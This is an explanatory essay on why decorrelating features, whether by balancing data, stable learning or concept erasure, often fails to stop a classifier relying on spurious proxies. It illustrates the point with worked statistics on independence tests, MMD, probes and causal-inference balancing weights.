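# Why decorrelating features often fails to stop a model relying on an unintended proxy

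## Proxies, and three ways to decorrelate them

In machine learning, a classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples how to assign a label to an input. The examples usually contain more patterns than the one its designer cares about. Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, use the task of telling cows from penguins in photographs. Cows mostly appear on grass and penguins mostly appear near snow, so the background predicts the animal. A classifier that relies on the background will do well on typical photographs and fail on a cow in the snow. Researchers call such a pattern a spurious correlation or a shortcut, and a common remedy is to remove the correlation. This often fails, partly because the photographs contain several different correlations that could be removed.

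Some invented numbers will help. Take 1,000 photographs:

| | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 475 | 25 |
| Penguin | 25 | 475 |

A rule based on the ground alone gets 950 of them right and the other 50 wrong.

### How a classifier comes to use the background

Training adjusts a network's internal weights in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong its predictions are. Grass is easy to detect because the network only needs to find a patch of green, whereas a cow's outline varies with pose and distance. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) describes how a network tends to fit the typical photographs by their background, after which the loss on them flattens out. This leaves little gradient (the signal that sets the direction of each adjustment) for learning to detect the animal itself. The exceptions still produce a large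 loss, but a big network can reduce it by memorising those 50 photographs.

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) prove in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* that a simple two-layer network can learn a proxy instead of the intended feature. Each input has d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The correct label depends on whether the first two coordinates differ (XOR), which neither coordinate reveals alone. A third coordinate is the proxy, like the grass, and matches the label in a fraction 1 − λ of cases. When the network is trained with stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, the weight on the third coordinate grows exponentially fast and holds back the weights that would detect XOR. As d grows, accuracy tends to 100% where the third coordinate matches the label and to 0% where it does not, even with enough data to learn XOR if the third coordinate were absent.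 The theorem requires the exceptions to become vanishingly rare, with λ shrinking faster than 1/log d. If λ stays constant instead, LaBonte and Muthukumar have preliminary evidence that the network eventually learns XOR but does not unlearn the shortcut.

The evidence from real photographs is less clear. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) ran a commercial image tagger on a photograph of a cow in an alpine pasture, and it gave the label "cow" with confidence 0.99. For a cow on a beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but not "cow". They also trained a classifier on pictures from fixed wildlife cameras, and its error rose from 19% at the cameras it had trained on to 41% at new ones. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced these errors to 8% and 20%, but the relative gap did not shrink, so background is probably not the only cause.

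### Label, proxy, representation, reliance

X is the input, here a photograph. The label Y is what the designer wants the model to predict, with Y = 1 for a cow and 0 for a penguin. The proxy Z is a feature that is correlated with the label in training but that the designer does not want the model to use, with Z = 1 for grass and 0 for snow. Which features count as proxies is a judgement about the task, since someone sorting photographs by habitat would want the model to use the grass. A neural network turns X into a representation R, a vector of numbers that it passes to its later layers or to another model. The final output is f(X).

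A model relies on the proxy if its output would change when the proxy changed and everything else relevant to the label stayed fixed. For example, a model relies on the background if replacing the grass under a cow with snow changes its answer from "cow" to something else. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) write X(z) for the input as it would have been if the proxy had taken the value z. They call a model counterfactually invariant if f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for every pair of values, so the model relies on the proxy if this equation fails for any pair. Ordinary datasets do not contain the same cow on both backgrounds, so people instead use statistics they can compute from the photographs they have, three of which matter here.

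Covariance measures whether two quantities rise and fall together:

Cov(Y, Z) = E[YZ] − E[Y]E[Z],

where E stands for an average. For the 1,000 photographs it is 0.475 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225, close to the maximum of 0.25 for two evenly split yes-or-no variables. (Correlation is covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, so the two are zero together.)

Independence, written Y ⊥ Z, requires P(Y = y, Z = z) = P(Y = y)P(Z = z) for all values y and z. If it held here, knowing the ground would not help to guess the animal.

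Conditional independence, written R ⊥ Z | Y, requires the same factorisation among cases that share a label: P(R = r, Z = z | Y = y) = P(R = r | Y = y)P(Z = z | Y = y). Among cows alone, or among penguins alone, R would then not help predict whether the animal stands on grass.

Zero covariance is equivalent to independence for two yes-or-no variables. But a representation with hundreds of coordinates can have zero covariance with Z without being independent of it, because covariance with Z measures only differences in averages.

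### Three operations with one name

The word "decorrelating" covers operations on three different pairs of things.

Balancing the data decorrelates the label Y and the proxy Z. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) define joint balancing as weighting each example by P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z). A cow on grass gets 0.25/0.475, or about 0.53, and a cow on snow gets 0.25/0.025 = 10, so each cell of the table counts as 250 photographs. Puli and colleagues write the same weights as P(Y)/P(Y | Z). Other ways to balance the data are to discard typical photographs until 25 remain in every cell, or to repeat the rare ones. Equalising only the classes or only the backgrounds would change nothing in this example because the collection already has 500 cows, 500 penguins, 500 grass scenes and 500 snow scenes.

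Stable learning also uses weights, but to make the input features unrelated to one another. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Stable Learning for Out-Of-Distribution Generalization*, give the example of dogs that mostly appear in water. The features of the dog and the water are correlated, so water comes to predict "dog". Because nobody has marked which features belong to the dog, their method decorrelates all the coordinates of R. *Sample Weight Averaging for Stable Prediction* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares two older versions. One picks weights that minimise the sum of squared covariances over all pairs of features. The other aims at full independence, with weights P(X₁)P(X₂)…P(Xₚ)/P(X₁, X₂, …, Xₚ) for features X₁ to Xₚ. Neither version needs anyone to record Z. But the weights must also separate features that belong together, such as horns and hooves. This gives most of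 the weight to a few unusual photographs, which shrinks the effective sample size, as Yu and colleagues point out.

Concept erasure edits the representation without changing the photographs or their weights. *LEACE* (2023) finds the smallest change to R, in mean squared distance, that gives every coordinate zero covariance with Z. Equivalently, the grass photographs and the snow photographs then have the same average representation. No linear predictor of Z from the edited R can then beat a constant guess, a property known as linear guardedness.

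Success with one of these operations is no evidence of success with the others. For example, R may still record the background in full detail after joint balancing, and erasure does not change how often the cows in the collection stand on grass.

### Four claims about one model

Someone who says that a model "no longer depends on the background" could mean any of the following.

- Cov(R, Z) = 0: photographs on grass and photographs on snow have the same average representation.
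- R ⊥ Z: no predictor of any kind, linear or not, can tell grass from snow by looking at R.
- R ⊥ Z | Y: no predictor can do so among the cows, or among the penguins.
- f(X(grass)) = f(X(snow)): the answer stays the same when the ground changes under the same animal.

None of the three statements about R is the same as the statement about the output. They differ partly because statements about R and Z describe a model together with a collection of photographs, so reweighting the collection can make them true without changing the model. For example, suppose a perfect detector's representation is a single number, 1 for a cow and 0 for a penguin. In the original collection Cov(R, Z) is 0.225, so R is correlated with the grass and therefore not independent of it. The balancing weights reduce the covariance to zero, but the detector doesn't respond to the ground in either collection. It also satisfies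 R ⊥ Z | Y in both, since R is constant once the label is fixed.

The opposite mismatch, in which a model passes tests of independence but still relies on the proxy, is more worrying for anyone who hopes to certify a model by statistics. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, construct an example from two fair coins, which can be adapted to photographs. Suppose the photographer used a flash on a random half of the pictures, and a classifier answers "cow" for grass with flash and for snow without flash, and "penguin" otherwise. Let R be that answer. Because the flash was a coin toss, R is independent of the ground, and so uncorrelated with it, both overall and within each class of animal. Yet changing the ground always flips the answer. Fawkes and Evans prove in general that, for a model with two possible outputs, no set of independence conditions puts any bound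 on how often the output would stay the same if Z changed.

*LEACE* assumes that a model uses a concept only if its output carries information about that concept. The flash classifier uses the background even though its output carries no information about it. This requires an exact cancellation that a trained network seems unlikely to learn, so the assumption may be harmless in practice.

Independence tests are still of some use. Veitch and colleagues show that when the label causes the input, as the animal in a photograph affects the image, a counterfactually invariant model must satisfy f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. So if the assumed causal structure is right, a model that fails this test relies on the proxy. For some other causal structures, invariance requires f(X) ⊥ Z instead. In each case, a model can pass the test without being invariant.

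### Waterbirds, CelebA and two measurements

Waterbirds is one of two image datasets that recur in this literature. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land. The kind of bird (waterbird or landbird) is Y, and the background is Z. In training, 95% of the birds have the matching background, and only 56 of the 4,795 images show a waterbird on land. In the test set, each kind of bird appears equally often on both backgrounds.

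CelebA is a dataset of celebrity faces. In the usual task, Y is whether the person's hair is blond and Z is the person's gender. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men.

The label and the proxy together divide each dataset into four groups. Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it performs worst, so it shows failures that average accuracy hides. In the table, "standard training" means minimising the average loss with no correction for the proxy. The figures for CLIP, a widely used model trained to match images with captions, come from *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026).

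| Model | Dataset | Average accuracy (%) | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training from a pretrained network (Sagawa and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 97.3 | 60.0 |
| Same | CelebA | 94.8 | 41.1 |
| Standard training from scratch (Li and colleagues) | Waterbirds | 88.8 | 32.2 |
| Same | CelebA | 92.4 | 50.5 |
| CLIP, with no training on the dataset (Zaazou and Thomas) | Waterbirds | 74.5 | 51.3 |

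CLIP was not trained on the skewed Waterbirds training set, so its gap must come from associations it learned from other data. Waterbirds is no longer a hard benchmark, though. Zaazou and Thomas first trained the image encoder to give an object the same representation when it was pasted onto many random backgrounds. They then trained a simple classifier on those representations, and it exceeded 90% accuracy on the worst group even when every bird in the classifier's training data had the matching background.

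Worst-group accuracy is indirect evidence of whether a model relies on a proxy. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) shows CLIP mistaking a jaguar for a cheetah even though it based its prediction on the parts of the image showing the animal. It also shows CLIP correctly identifying a water ouzel from the surrounding water. Low accuracy in the cow-on-snow group could likewise mean that the model cannot recognise the breed of cow in those images, rather than that it relies on the background.

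The other common measurement is the probe, a small model that a researcher trains to predict Z from R. If it beats chance on photographs it has not seen, R contains information about the background. If a linear probe does no better than chance, a nonlinear one might still succeed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) adds that a probe that pools all the photographs can miss information that is plain among those with the same label. A successful probe shows only that R contains the information. To test whether later layers use that information, a researcher has to change R or X and observe the output.

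## Why zero correlation is weaker than independence

When the proxy has two values, R ⊥ Z means that R has the same distribution for the grass photographs as for the snow photographs. To look for a difference, one can choose a function f, compute f(R) for every photograph and compare the averages of the two groups. This comparison is itself a covariance, because

Cov(f(R), Z) = p(1 − p) × (E[f(R) | Z = 1] − E[f(R) | Z = 0]),

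where p is the fraction of photographs on grass. If Cov(R, Z) = 0, the averages agree for every linear f, but they may still differ for R² or |R|. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, start from a lemma that shows how much more independence requires: two distributions are identical if and only if every bounded continuous function has the same average under both. Whether someone can recover the background from a decorrelated R therefore depends on which functions they try.

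### Equal means, unequal spread

Suppose half of the photographs are on grass and half on snow, and R is a photograph's brightness minus the average brightness of its group. On grass, R is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. Snow ranges from glare to deep shade, so there R is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. The covariance of R and Z is zero. The best straight-line prediction of Z from R therefore has slope Cov(R, Z)/Var(R) = 0, and the prediction is one half for every photograph.

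Suppose a rule guesses "grass" whenever |R| is below 1.36 and "snow" otherwise. The two bell curves cross at this cut-off, where r² is (8/3) ln 2, or about 1.85, and the grass curve is higher inside it. About 83% of the grass photographs fall inside the cut-off and about 50% of the snow photographs fall outside it, so the rule is right about 66% of the time. A linear predictor could also use the difference if it received R² as an input, because R² averages 1 on grass and 4 on snow.

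Even a one-sided cut-off, guessing "snow" when R is above 1.36 and "grass" otherwise, is right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. This doesn't contradict linear guardedness, which concerns scores such as squared error and log loss (the usual training loss for classifiers), not the share of correct answers.

Medical data can have the same pattern. *Energy balancing of covariate distributions* (Huling and Mak, 2024) discusses a study of right heart catheterization, a diagnostic procedure for intensive-care patients. Both younger and older patients were less likely to receive it, so correcting for average age does not capture how the ages of patients who received it differ from those of patients who did not.

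### Matching more than the mean

In the brightness example, matching the variances as well would make the two groups' distributions identical, because a normal distribution is fully determined by its mean and variance. More generally, if all moments up to order k agree between the groups, then every polynomial in R of degree k or less has the same average in both, because a polynomial is a weighted sum of powers. (When R is a vector, its moments include averages of products of different coordinates.)

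Removing the correlation usually leaves some dependence. Gretton and colleagues compare a normal distribution with a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, both with mean 0 and variance 1. Their third moments are also both zero, so every cubic polynomial has the same average under the two, but their fourth moments are 3 and 6. If R is normal in one group and Laplace in the other, guessing "Laplace" when |R| is below 0.49 or above 2.34 identifies the group correctly about 57% of the time.

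Parity gives a more extreme case. Let R consist of k independent fair bits, and let Z be 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. Given any k − 1 of the bits, the remaining bit is still a fair coin, and flipping it flips Z, so Z is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Every set of fewer than k bits is therefore independent of Z. A product of fewer than k coordinates involves fewer than k bits, so all moments of R of order below k are the same for Z = 0 and Z = 1. Yet all k bits together determine Z. For k = 2, Z is the XOR function that LaBonte and Muthukumar used as their label.

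With k = 20, and the bits written as +1 and −1, there are 1,048,575 products of one or more different bits. Only the product of all twenty has non-zero covariance with Z. Checking every bit, pair and triple would cover 1,350 of these products and find no covariance with Z.

| What agrees between the groups | Functions that then have equal averages | A difference that can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Means | Linear functions | Variance 1 against variance 4 |
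| Moments up to order 2 | Polynomials of degree 2 | Normal against Laplace |
| Moments up to order k − 1 | Polynomials of degree k − 1 | Parity of k bits |
| Whole distributions | All bounded functions | None |

Agreement of all moments is still slightly weaker than the condition in the last row. For example, the lognormal distribution (the distribution of the exponential of a normal variable) shares all its moments with some other distributions.

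### Comparing whole distributions

Nobody can compare infinitely many moments one at a time. The tutorial *Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Space, Mercer's Theorem, Eigenfunctions, Nyström Method* (2021) presents the maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, as a tractable substitute. It belongs to a family of distances that Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues (2009) describe in *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures*. Each distance in the family starts from a class F of functions and takes the largest difference in group averages that any of them achieves:

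γ(F) = the supremum, over f in F, of |E[f(G)] − E[f(S)]|,

where G and S are the representations of a random grass photograph and a random snow photograph.

If F contains every function with values between −1 and 1, γ(F) is the total variation distance. In the brightness example it is about 0.65. The best possible accuracy for two equally large groups is one half plus a quarter of this distance, or 66%, so no rule beats the cut-off at 1.36. But a direct estimate of total variation from a sample is useless when R is continuous. No two photographs have exactly the same brightness, so some function in F equals 1 on every grass photograph in the sample and −1 on every snow photograph. The estimate is therefore always 2, the maximum, even if the two distributions are identical.

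MMD avoids this by limiting F to fairly smooth functions. It uses a kernel k(r, r′), which scores how similar two representations are. The Gaussian kernel exp(−(r − r′)²/2), for instance, is 1 when they are equal and falls towards 0 as they move apart. With r′ fixed, the kernel is a bump centred on r′. Weighted sums of such bumps, together with their limits, make up the kernel's function space, whose technical name is a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. Each function in the space has a norm ‖f‖, which is larger for taller and more jagged functions, and F contains those with norm at most 1. The supremum then has a closed form:

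MMD² = E[k(G, G′)] + E[k(S, S′)] − 2E[k(G, S)],

where G′ and S′ come from a second grass photograph and a second snow photograph. The formula compares similarity within the groups with similarity between them. In the brightness example, the Gaussian kernel gives 0.577 + 0.333 − 0.816 = 0.094, so the MMD is about 0.31.

The MMD also limits how far apart the group averages can be for functions with larger norms. The space has an inner product for which f(r) = ⟨f, k(·, r)⟩. Averaging over the grass photographs gives E[f(G)] = ⟨f, μ_G⟩, where μ_G is the average of the bumps centred on them, and the snow photographs have an average bump μ_S in the same way. Subtracting one from the other and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

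|E[f(G)] − E[f(S)]| = |⟨f, μ_G − μ_S⟩| ≤ ‖f‖ × MMD.

For example, f(r) = exp(−r²/2) has norm 1. It averages 0.71 on grass and 0.45 on snow, a gap of 0.26, within the limit of 0.31. The limit is loose for functions with a large norm, and it doesn't apply to functions outside the space. The indicator of |R| < 1.36 is outside the space because it has jumps, and its gap is 0.32.

### Characteristic kernels

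A kernel is characteristic if its MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The Gaussian kernel is characteristic, but some kernels are not. With the kernel k(r, r′) = rr′, the MMD is the difference between the means, so it is zero whenever Cov(R, Z) is zero. The kernel (1 + rr′)² compares only means and second moments, so its MMD would be zero for the normal and Laplace distributions above.

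When a kernel depends only on the difference r − r′, the squared MMD is a weighted sum of squared differences between the two distributions' Fourier transforms, and the kernel sets the weight at each frequency. Sriperumbudur and colleagues show that such a kernel, if bounded and continuous, is characteristic if and only if it gives some weight to every band of frequencies.

### HSIC and energy distance

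MMD compares two groups, but some proxies have many values, such as the percentage of a photograph that grass covers. For these there is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, or HSIC, which *Measuring Statistical Dependence with Hilbert-Schmidt Norms* (2005) introduced. It is the squared MMD between the actual joint distribution of R and Z and the distribution P(R)P(Z) that they would have if they were independent. With a kernel k for R and a kernel l for Z,

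HSIC = E[k(R, R′) l(Z, Z′)] + E[k(R, R′)] E[l(Z, Z′)] − 2E[a(R) b(Z)],

where R′ and Z′ belong to a second, independently chosen photograph, a(R) is the average of k(R, R′) over R′, and b(Z) is the average of l(Z, Z′) over Z′.

*Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) explains HSIC as an extension of ordinary covariance. The sum of the squared covariances between each coordinate of R and each coordinate of Z measures linear dependence. HSIC replaces the coordinates with functions f(R) and g(Z) from the two kernels' spaces. If both kernels are characteristic, HSIC is zero exactly when R ⊥ Z, which is why some erasure algorithms, including the one in that paper, try to minimise it. For a yes-or-no proxy that splits the photographs evenly, if l is 1 for two photographs with the same background and 0 otherwise, HSIC equals MMD²/8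 and so adds no information beyond MMD.

Energy distance uses ordinary distances between points:

Energy distance = 2E‖G − S‖ − E‖G − G′‖ − E‖S − S′‖.

Energy distance is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise. In the brightness example it is 0.18. Huling and Mak choose balancing weights by minimising a version of it, partly because it requires no choice of kernel and no tuning. However, Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013) prove in *Equivalence of Distance-Based and RKHS-Based Statistics in Hypothesis Testing* that energy distance is exactly 2 × MMD² for the kernel ½(‖r‖ + ‖r′‖ − ‖r − r′‖). A related statistic, distance covariance, is 4 × HSIC for kernels of this type. Using energy distance therefore means fixing the kernel in advance, and Sejdinovic and colleagues find that other kernels from the same family can give more sensitive tests.

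### When zero covariance is enough

If R and Z are jointly normal, zero covariance does imply independence. Joint normality means that every weighted sum of the variables has a normal distribution. The means, variances and covariances then determine the joint density. When the covariances between R and Z are zero, the exponent of the density splits into one part containing only R and another containing only Z, so the density factorises.

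Zero correlation doesn't guarantee that R and Z are independent, even if each is normally distributed. Let R be a standard normal variable, toss a fair coin, and set Z = R for heads and Z = −R for tails. Z is then also normal, and its covariance with R is zero, but the two are dependent because |Z| always equals |R|.

A yes-or-no proxy Z has only two values, so it can't be jointly normal with a real-valued R. The nearest useful case for photographs is an R that is normal within each group, with the same variances and covariances in both. The groups can then differ only in their means, so matching the means makes R independent of Z. The brightness example fails this condition because the two groups' variances are 1 and 4. The hundreds of coordinates in a trained network are unlikely to satisfy it exactly.

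### What a probe at chance shows

A probe is also a search through a class of functions. Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues (2009) prove in *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* that, for a suitable choice of loss, γ(F) is minus the lowest expected loss of a classifier restricted to functions in F. γ(F) is zero exactly when no function in F does better than a constant guess on that loss. So a probe that performs at chance shows at most that functions in its class do not reveal Z. For instance, a linear probe fails when Z is the parity of twenty bits in R, although R determines Z completely.

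A more flexible probe may not help. Suppose a probe memorises the value of Z for each pattern of twenty bits in its training data. With 10,000 training examples, it covers fewer than 1% of the 1,048,576 possible patterns, so its accuracy on new examples is about 50.5%. A probe that can only represent the parity of some subset of the bits needs only a few dozen examples to identify the subset and get every answer right. The memorising probe can represent far more functions, but 10,000 examples are too few to determine which one is correct.

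With unlimited data, a test with a characteristic kernel could detect any difference between two groups' distributions, since its MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. But Gretton and colleagues show that, for any fixed sample size, no test can guarantee to detect every difference. Suppose R is continuous in one group, and the other group consists of m² values drawn from the first group's distribution, each equally likely. If m = 1,000, the second group is a fixed list of a million values, and someone with the list could identify the group almost without error. But a sample of 1,000 from the list has a better than 60% chance of containing no repeats, and without repeats it looks just like a sample from the first group.

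Any conclusion from a finite sample therefore needs an assumption about the kind of dependence that might exist. Akbari and colleagues assume that it is smooth. They note that without some such restriction, one can find very complex functions that make independent variables appear dependent in a sample.

The assumption matters because a dependence can be strong without being smooth. Suppose R is standard normal on grass, and on snow that density is multiplied by 1 + sin(10r), which adds fine ripples. Guessing "snow" when sin(10R) is positive is right about 66% of the time, as good as the best rule in the brightness example. But the MMD with the same Gaussian kernel is about 0.00000003, compared with 0.31 before. Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that, under conditions on the kernel, two different distributions can have an MMD arbitrarily close to zero. Their examples use high-frequency differences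 like these ripples, to which the kernel gives little weight.

With 500 photographs in each group, one of the tests in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* reports a difference if the estimated MMD exceeds 0.22, a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5%. For the ripples, each group would need more than 10¹⁶ photographs before the threshold fell to the true MMD, but someone who already suspected sin(10R) could confirm it with about a hundred photographs.

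The same gap affects methods that approximate a kernel. Dou, Zheng and colleagues (2022), in *Decorrelate Irrelevant, Purify Relevant*, transform each feature with a limited number of random waves of the form √2 cos(ωr + φ), then reweight the data to decorrelate the waves. They say this removes all kinds of dependence between features. But zero covariance between the chosen waves rules out correlation only between weighted sums of those waves. They draw ω from a standard normal distribution, so the waves would practically never include a frequency near 10.

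Tests can also miss dependence in less contrived data. In *A Kernel Statistical Test of Independence* (2007), Gretton, Fukumizu and colleagues took pairs of independent variables, mostly non-normal, and rotated them by up to 45 degrees, which made them dependent but left them uncorrelated. They then added dimensions of noise and tried several tests on samples of 128 to 2,048 points. The HSIC test generally did well near 45 degrees but was unreliable at small angles, and detection became harder with more dimensions and fewer samples. A test that divides the space into bins and counts the points in each never found the dependence in four dimensions, even with 2,048 points.

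The accuracy of a probe is uncertain too. If a probe gets exactly 50% on 1,000 new photographs from two equal groups, the usual 95% margin is about 3 percentage points, so its true accuracy could be 53%. Training may also have missed a better function that the probe could represent. A failed probe is still useful evidence if it had enough data to search its class of functions well and the model that will read R is limited to a narrower class. It doesn't rule out recovery by some other function, so a report of "no leakage" should state the type of probe and the amount of data used.

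## Which dependencies sample weights can remove

The simplest balancing weights remove more than covariance. If someone has recorded Y and Z and each has only a few values, the joint balancing weight P(Y)P(Z)/P(Y, Z) makes them independent. Weighting multiplies the share of photographs in each cell of the table by that cell's weight, so the new share is

P(y, z) × P(y)P(z)/P(y, z) = P(y)P(z).

The proportion of cows stays the same, and so does the proportion of grass scenes. Take 100 photographs:

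| | Grass | Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cow | 45, each with weight 0.56 | 5, each with weight 5 |
| Penguin | 5, each with weight 5 | 45, each with weight 0.56 |

Each cell then counts as 25 photographs, and the ground no longer helps to guess the animal.

The price is that ten photographs now carry half of the total weight. The usual measure of this loss, from the survey statistician Leslie Kish, is the effective sample size,

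n_eff = (Σw)²/Σw².

The effective sample size, n_eff, is the number of equally weighted cases that would give an average with the same variance, assuming all cases are independent and equally noisy. Here the weights sum to 100 and their squares sum to 278, so n_eff is 100²/278, or about 36. In a table with this symmetry, if a fraction e of the photographs are exceptions, n_eff is 4e(1 − e) times the original number. That is 19% of the original number when 5% are exceptions, and 4% when 1% are. Discarding typical photographs until every cell had five would leave only 20, so weighting wastes less data. But anything a model learns specifically about cows on snow still comes from five photographs.

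### Empty cells and unrecorded proxies

Suppose the collection has no cows on snow at all. For two yes-or-no variables,

Cov(Y, Z) = P(cow, grass) P(penguin, snow) − P(cow, snow) P(penguin, grass).

Because there are no cows on snow, the second product is zero whatever the weights are. The first is zero only if the weights remove every cow on grass, which leaves no cows, or every penguin on snow, which leaves no snow scenes. So no weights can make animal and background independent while keeping both animals and both backgrounds in the data. A combination can also be missing from a sample by chance. If one photograph in a thousand shows a cow on snow, a sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing none.

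Researchers who estimate the effects of medical treatments face the same problem. Their requirement, called positivity, is that every kind of patient must have some chance of receiving each treatment. *Partially Retargeted Balancing Weights for Causal Effect Estimation Under Positivity Violations* (2025) handles violations by changing which effect is estimated. At one setting, its weights target the average effect in the overlap population, which consists of patients who could plausibly have received either treatment. In the photographs, the overlap would be the grass scenes, since only they include both animals. Balancing those scenes is possible but gives a classifier no information about cows on snow.

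Joint balancing also requires a record of Z. Makar, Packer and colleagues (2021), in *Causally Motivated Shortcut Removal Using Auxiliary Labels*, rely on extra labels for the proxy, which they say are typically available at training time. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) instead estimates such labels, which can be continuous and have many dimensions. It then uses permutation weighting, which randomly shuffles the Y values in a copy of the data, so that Y and Z are independent in the copy, and trains a classifier to tell real pairs (Y, Z) from shuffled ones. If the classifier gives a pair probability q of being shuffled, q/(1 − q) estimates the pair's joint balancing weight. This avoids counting cells, which helps when some groups are small, but it still can't supply pairs that are absent from the real data.

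Weighting does not remove the link between the label and a proxy that nobody has recorded or estimated. All photographs of the same animal on the same ground get the same weight, so the proportion of them that contain the proxy does not change. If a watermark appears on 90% of the cow photographs and 10% of the penguin photographs on either ground, those percentages stay the same after weighting.

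Weighting can even strengthen the label's correlation with an unrecorded feature. Suppose all five pictures of cows on snow, and no others, have the same photographer's watermark. Those pictures are 10% of the cow photographs, but weighting gives them half of the cows' total weight. The watermark's covariance with the label rises from 0.025 to 0.125.

### Matching chosen moments

Many proxies are continuous, such as brightness, or consist of dozens of measurements. Few photographs then share the same values, so researchers have to choose which properties of the distributions the weights should match. Most research on this choice comes from medicine and economics, where the two groups are treated and untreated people, and the covariates C are characteristics such as age that may affect both the treatment and the outcome. The weights should make C independent of treatment. For the photographs,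 the two groups would be the cows and the penguins, and C would be the proxy Z.

Entropy balancing picks the weights closest to uniform for which chosen moments of C, such as its mean, agree exactly across the groups. The covariate balancing propensity score, or CBPS, starts from a model e(C) of the probability that a person with covariates C receives the treatment. Treated people get weights proportional to 1/e(C) and untreated people get weights proportional to 1/(1 − e(C)). As *Choosing Covariate Balancing Methods for Causal Inference* explains, the basic version chooses the model's coefficients so that

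Σ [T/e(C) − (1 − T)/(1 − e(C))] C = 0,

where T is 1 for treated people and 0 for the rest, and the sum runs over everyone in the study. This equates the weighted totals of each covariate. Replacing the last C with C² would equate the squares instead.

Bias can arise from any function of C that the weights leave unmatched. Let m₁(C) be the average outcome with treatment for people with covariates C, and m₀(C) the average without it. Huling and Mak show that, apart from errors that average out, the error in the estimated effect is

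(weighted average of m₁ among the treated − average of m₁ over everyone) − (weighted average of m₀ among the untreated − average of m₀ over everyone).

For example, suppose C is normal with mean 0 in both groups, but its variance is 1 among the treated and 4 among the untreated. Let the average outcome for a given C be C² with or without treatment, so the true effect is zero. The means already agree, so entropy balancing on the mean leaves all the weights equal. The average outcome is then 1 among the treated and 4 among the untreated, so the estimated effect is −3.

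Matching C² as well would remove this bias. *Entropy Balancing is Doubly Robust* (Zhao and Percival, 2017) shows that entropy balancing gives the right answer in large samples if either the average outcome or the log-odds of treatment is linear in the functions it matches. Both are quadratic in the example, so both conditions fail when only the mean of C is matched and hold once the mean of C² is matched too.

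An unmatched function does no harm in a medical study if the outcome doesn't depend on it. A classifier is a harder case because any difference in brightness that remains between cows and penguins after weighting can help predict the label, and training searches for such differences.

Huang, Vegetabile and colleagues measured how much the choice of moments matters in *Balancing Higher Moments Matters for Causal Estimation* (2021). They extended a 2017 simulation study by Setodji and colleagues, which had found that a method based on boosted decision trees could beat entropy balancing and CBPS when treatment and outcome depended nonlinearly on the covariates. The earlier study had matched only means, the default in most software. Huang and colleagues combined the same seven treatment models and five outcome models into 35 scenarios. They tried six choices of variables to include, ran each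 version 1,000 times, and matched means alone, then means and squares, then means, squares and cubes. The table gives the absolute bias of the estimated effect for four of the treatment models.

| What treatment depended on | Boosted trees | Entropy balancing: means | Means and squares | Up to cubes | Default CBPS: means | Means and squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear terms only | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
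| Also three squares | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.49 | 0.20 |
| Also several products | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Also squares and products | 0.38 | 0.36 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.16 |

Adding squares removed most of the bias where the bias was large, and did no harm in the linear case. The default CBPS improved less because it also fits the pattern of treatment, so it satisfies the balancing equations only approximately. A version that used only the balancing equations reached 0.09 in the last scenario, the same as entropy balancing.

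The simulation favours second moments, though. Treatment depended on the covariates only through linear terms, squares and products, so adding squares matched some of the functions that created the dependence. With real data, nobody knows those functions in advance.

### Matching whole distributions

Energy balancing does not require the analyst to choose which moments to balance. It uses the non-negative weights that minimise the energy distance between each weighted group and the whole sample. Huling and Mak prove that the squared bias from each group is at most a constant times this distance, provided the average outcome is a smooth enough function of the covariates. The constant depends on the outcome function, which is unknown. *Energy Balancing Weights for Mediation Analysis* (2026) therefore cautions that in finite samples the method reduces a discrepancy between distributions but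 does not directly control the bias for an arbitrary outcome.

Huling and Mak compared energy balancing with moment matching on data from the heart catheterization study, balancing 65 covariates across 5,735 patients, of whom 2,184 had the procedure. The total energy distance was 8.20 without weights, 0.43 with weights that matched all 65 means exactly, and 0.32 with energy balancing, so the means accounted for most of the imbalance in this dataset. The estimated reduction in 30-day survival from the procedure was 7.4 percentage points without weights, 5.5 with matched means and 5.0 with energy balancing, but the true figure is unknown.

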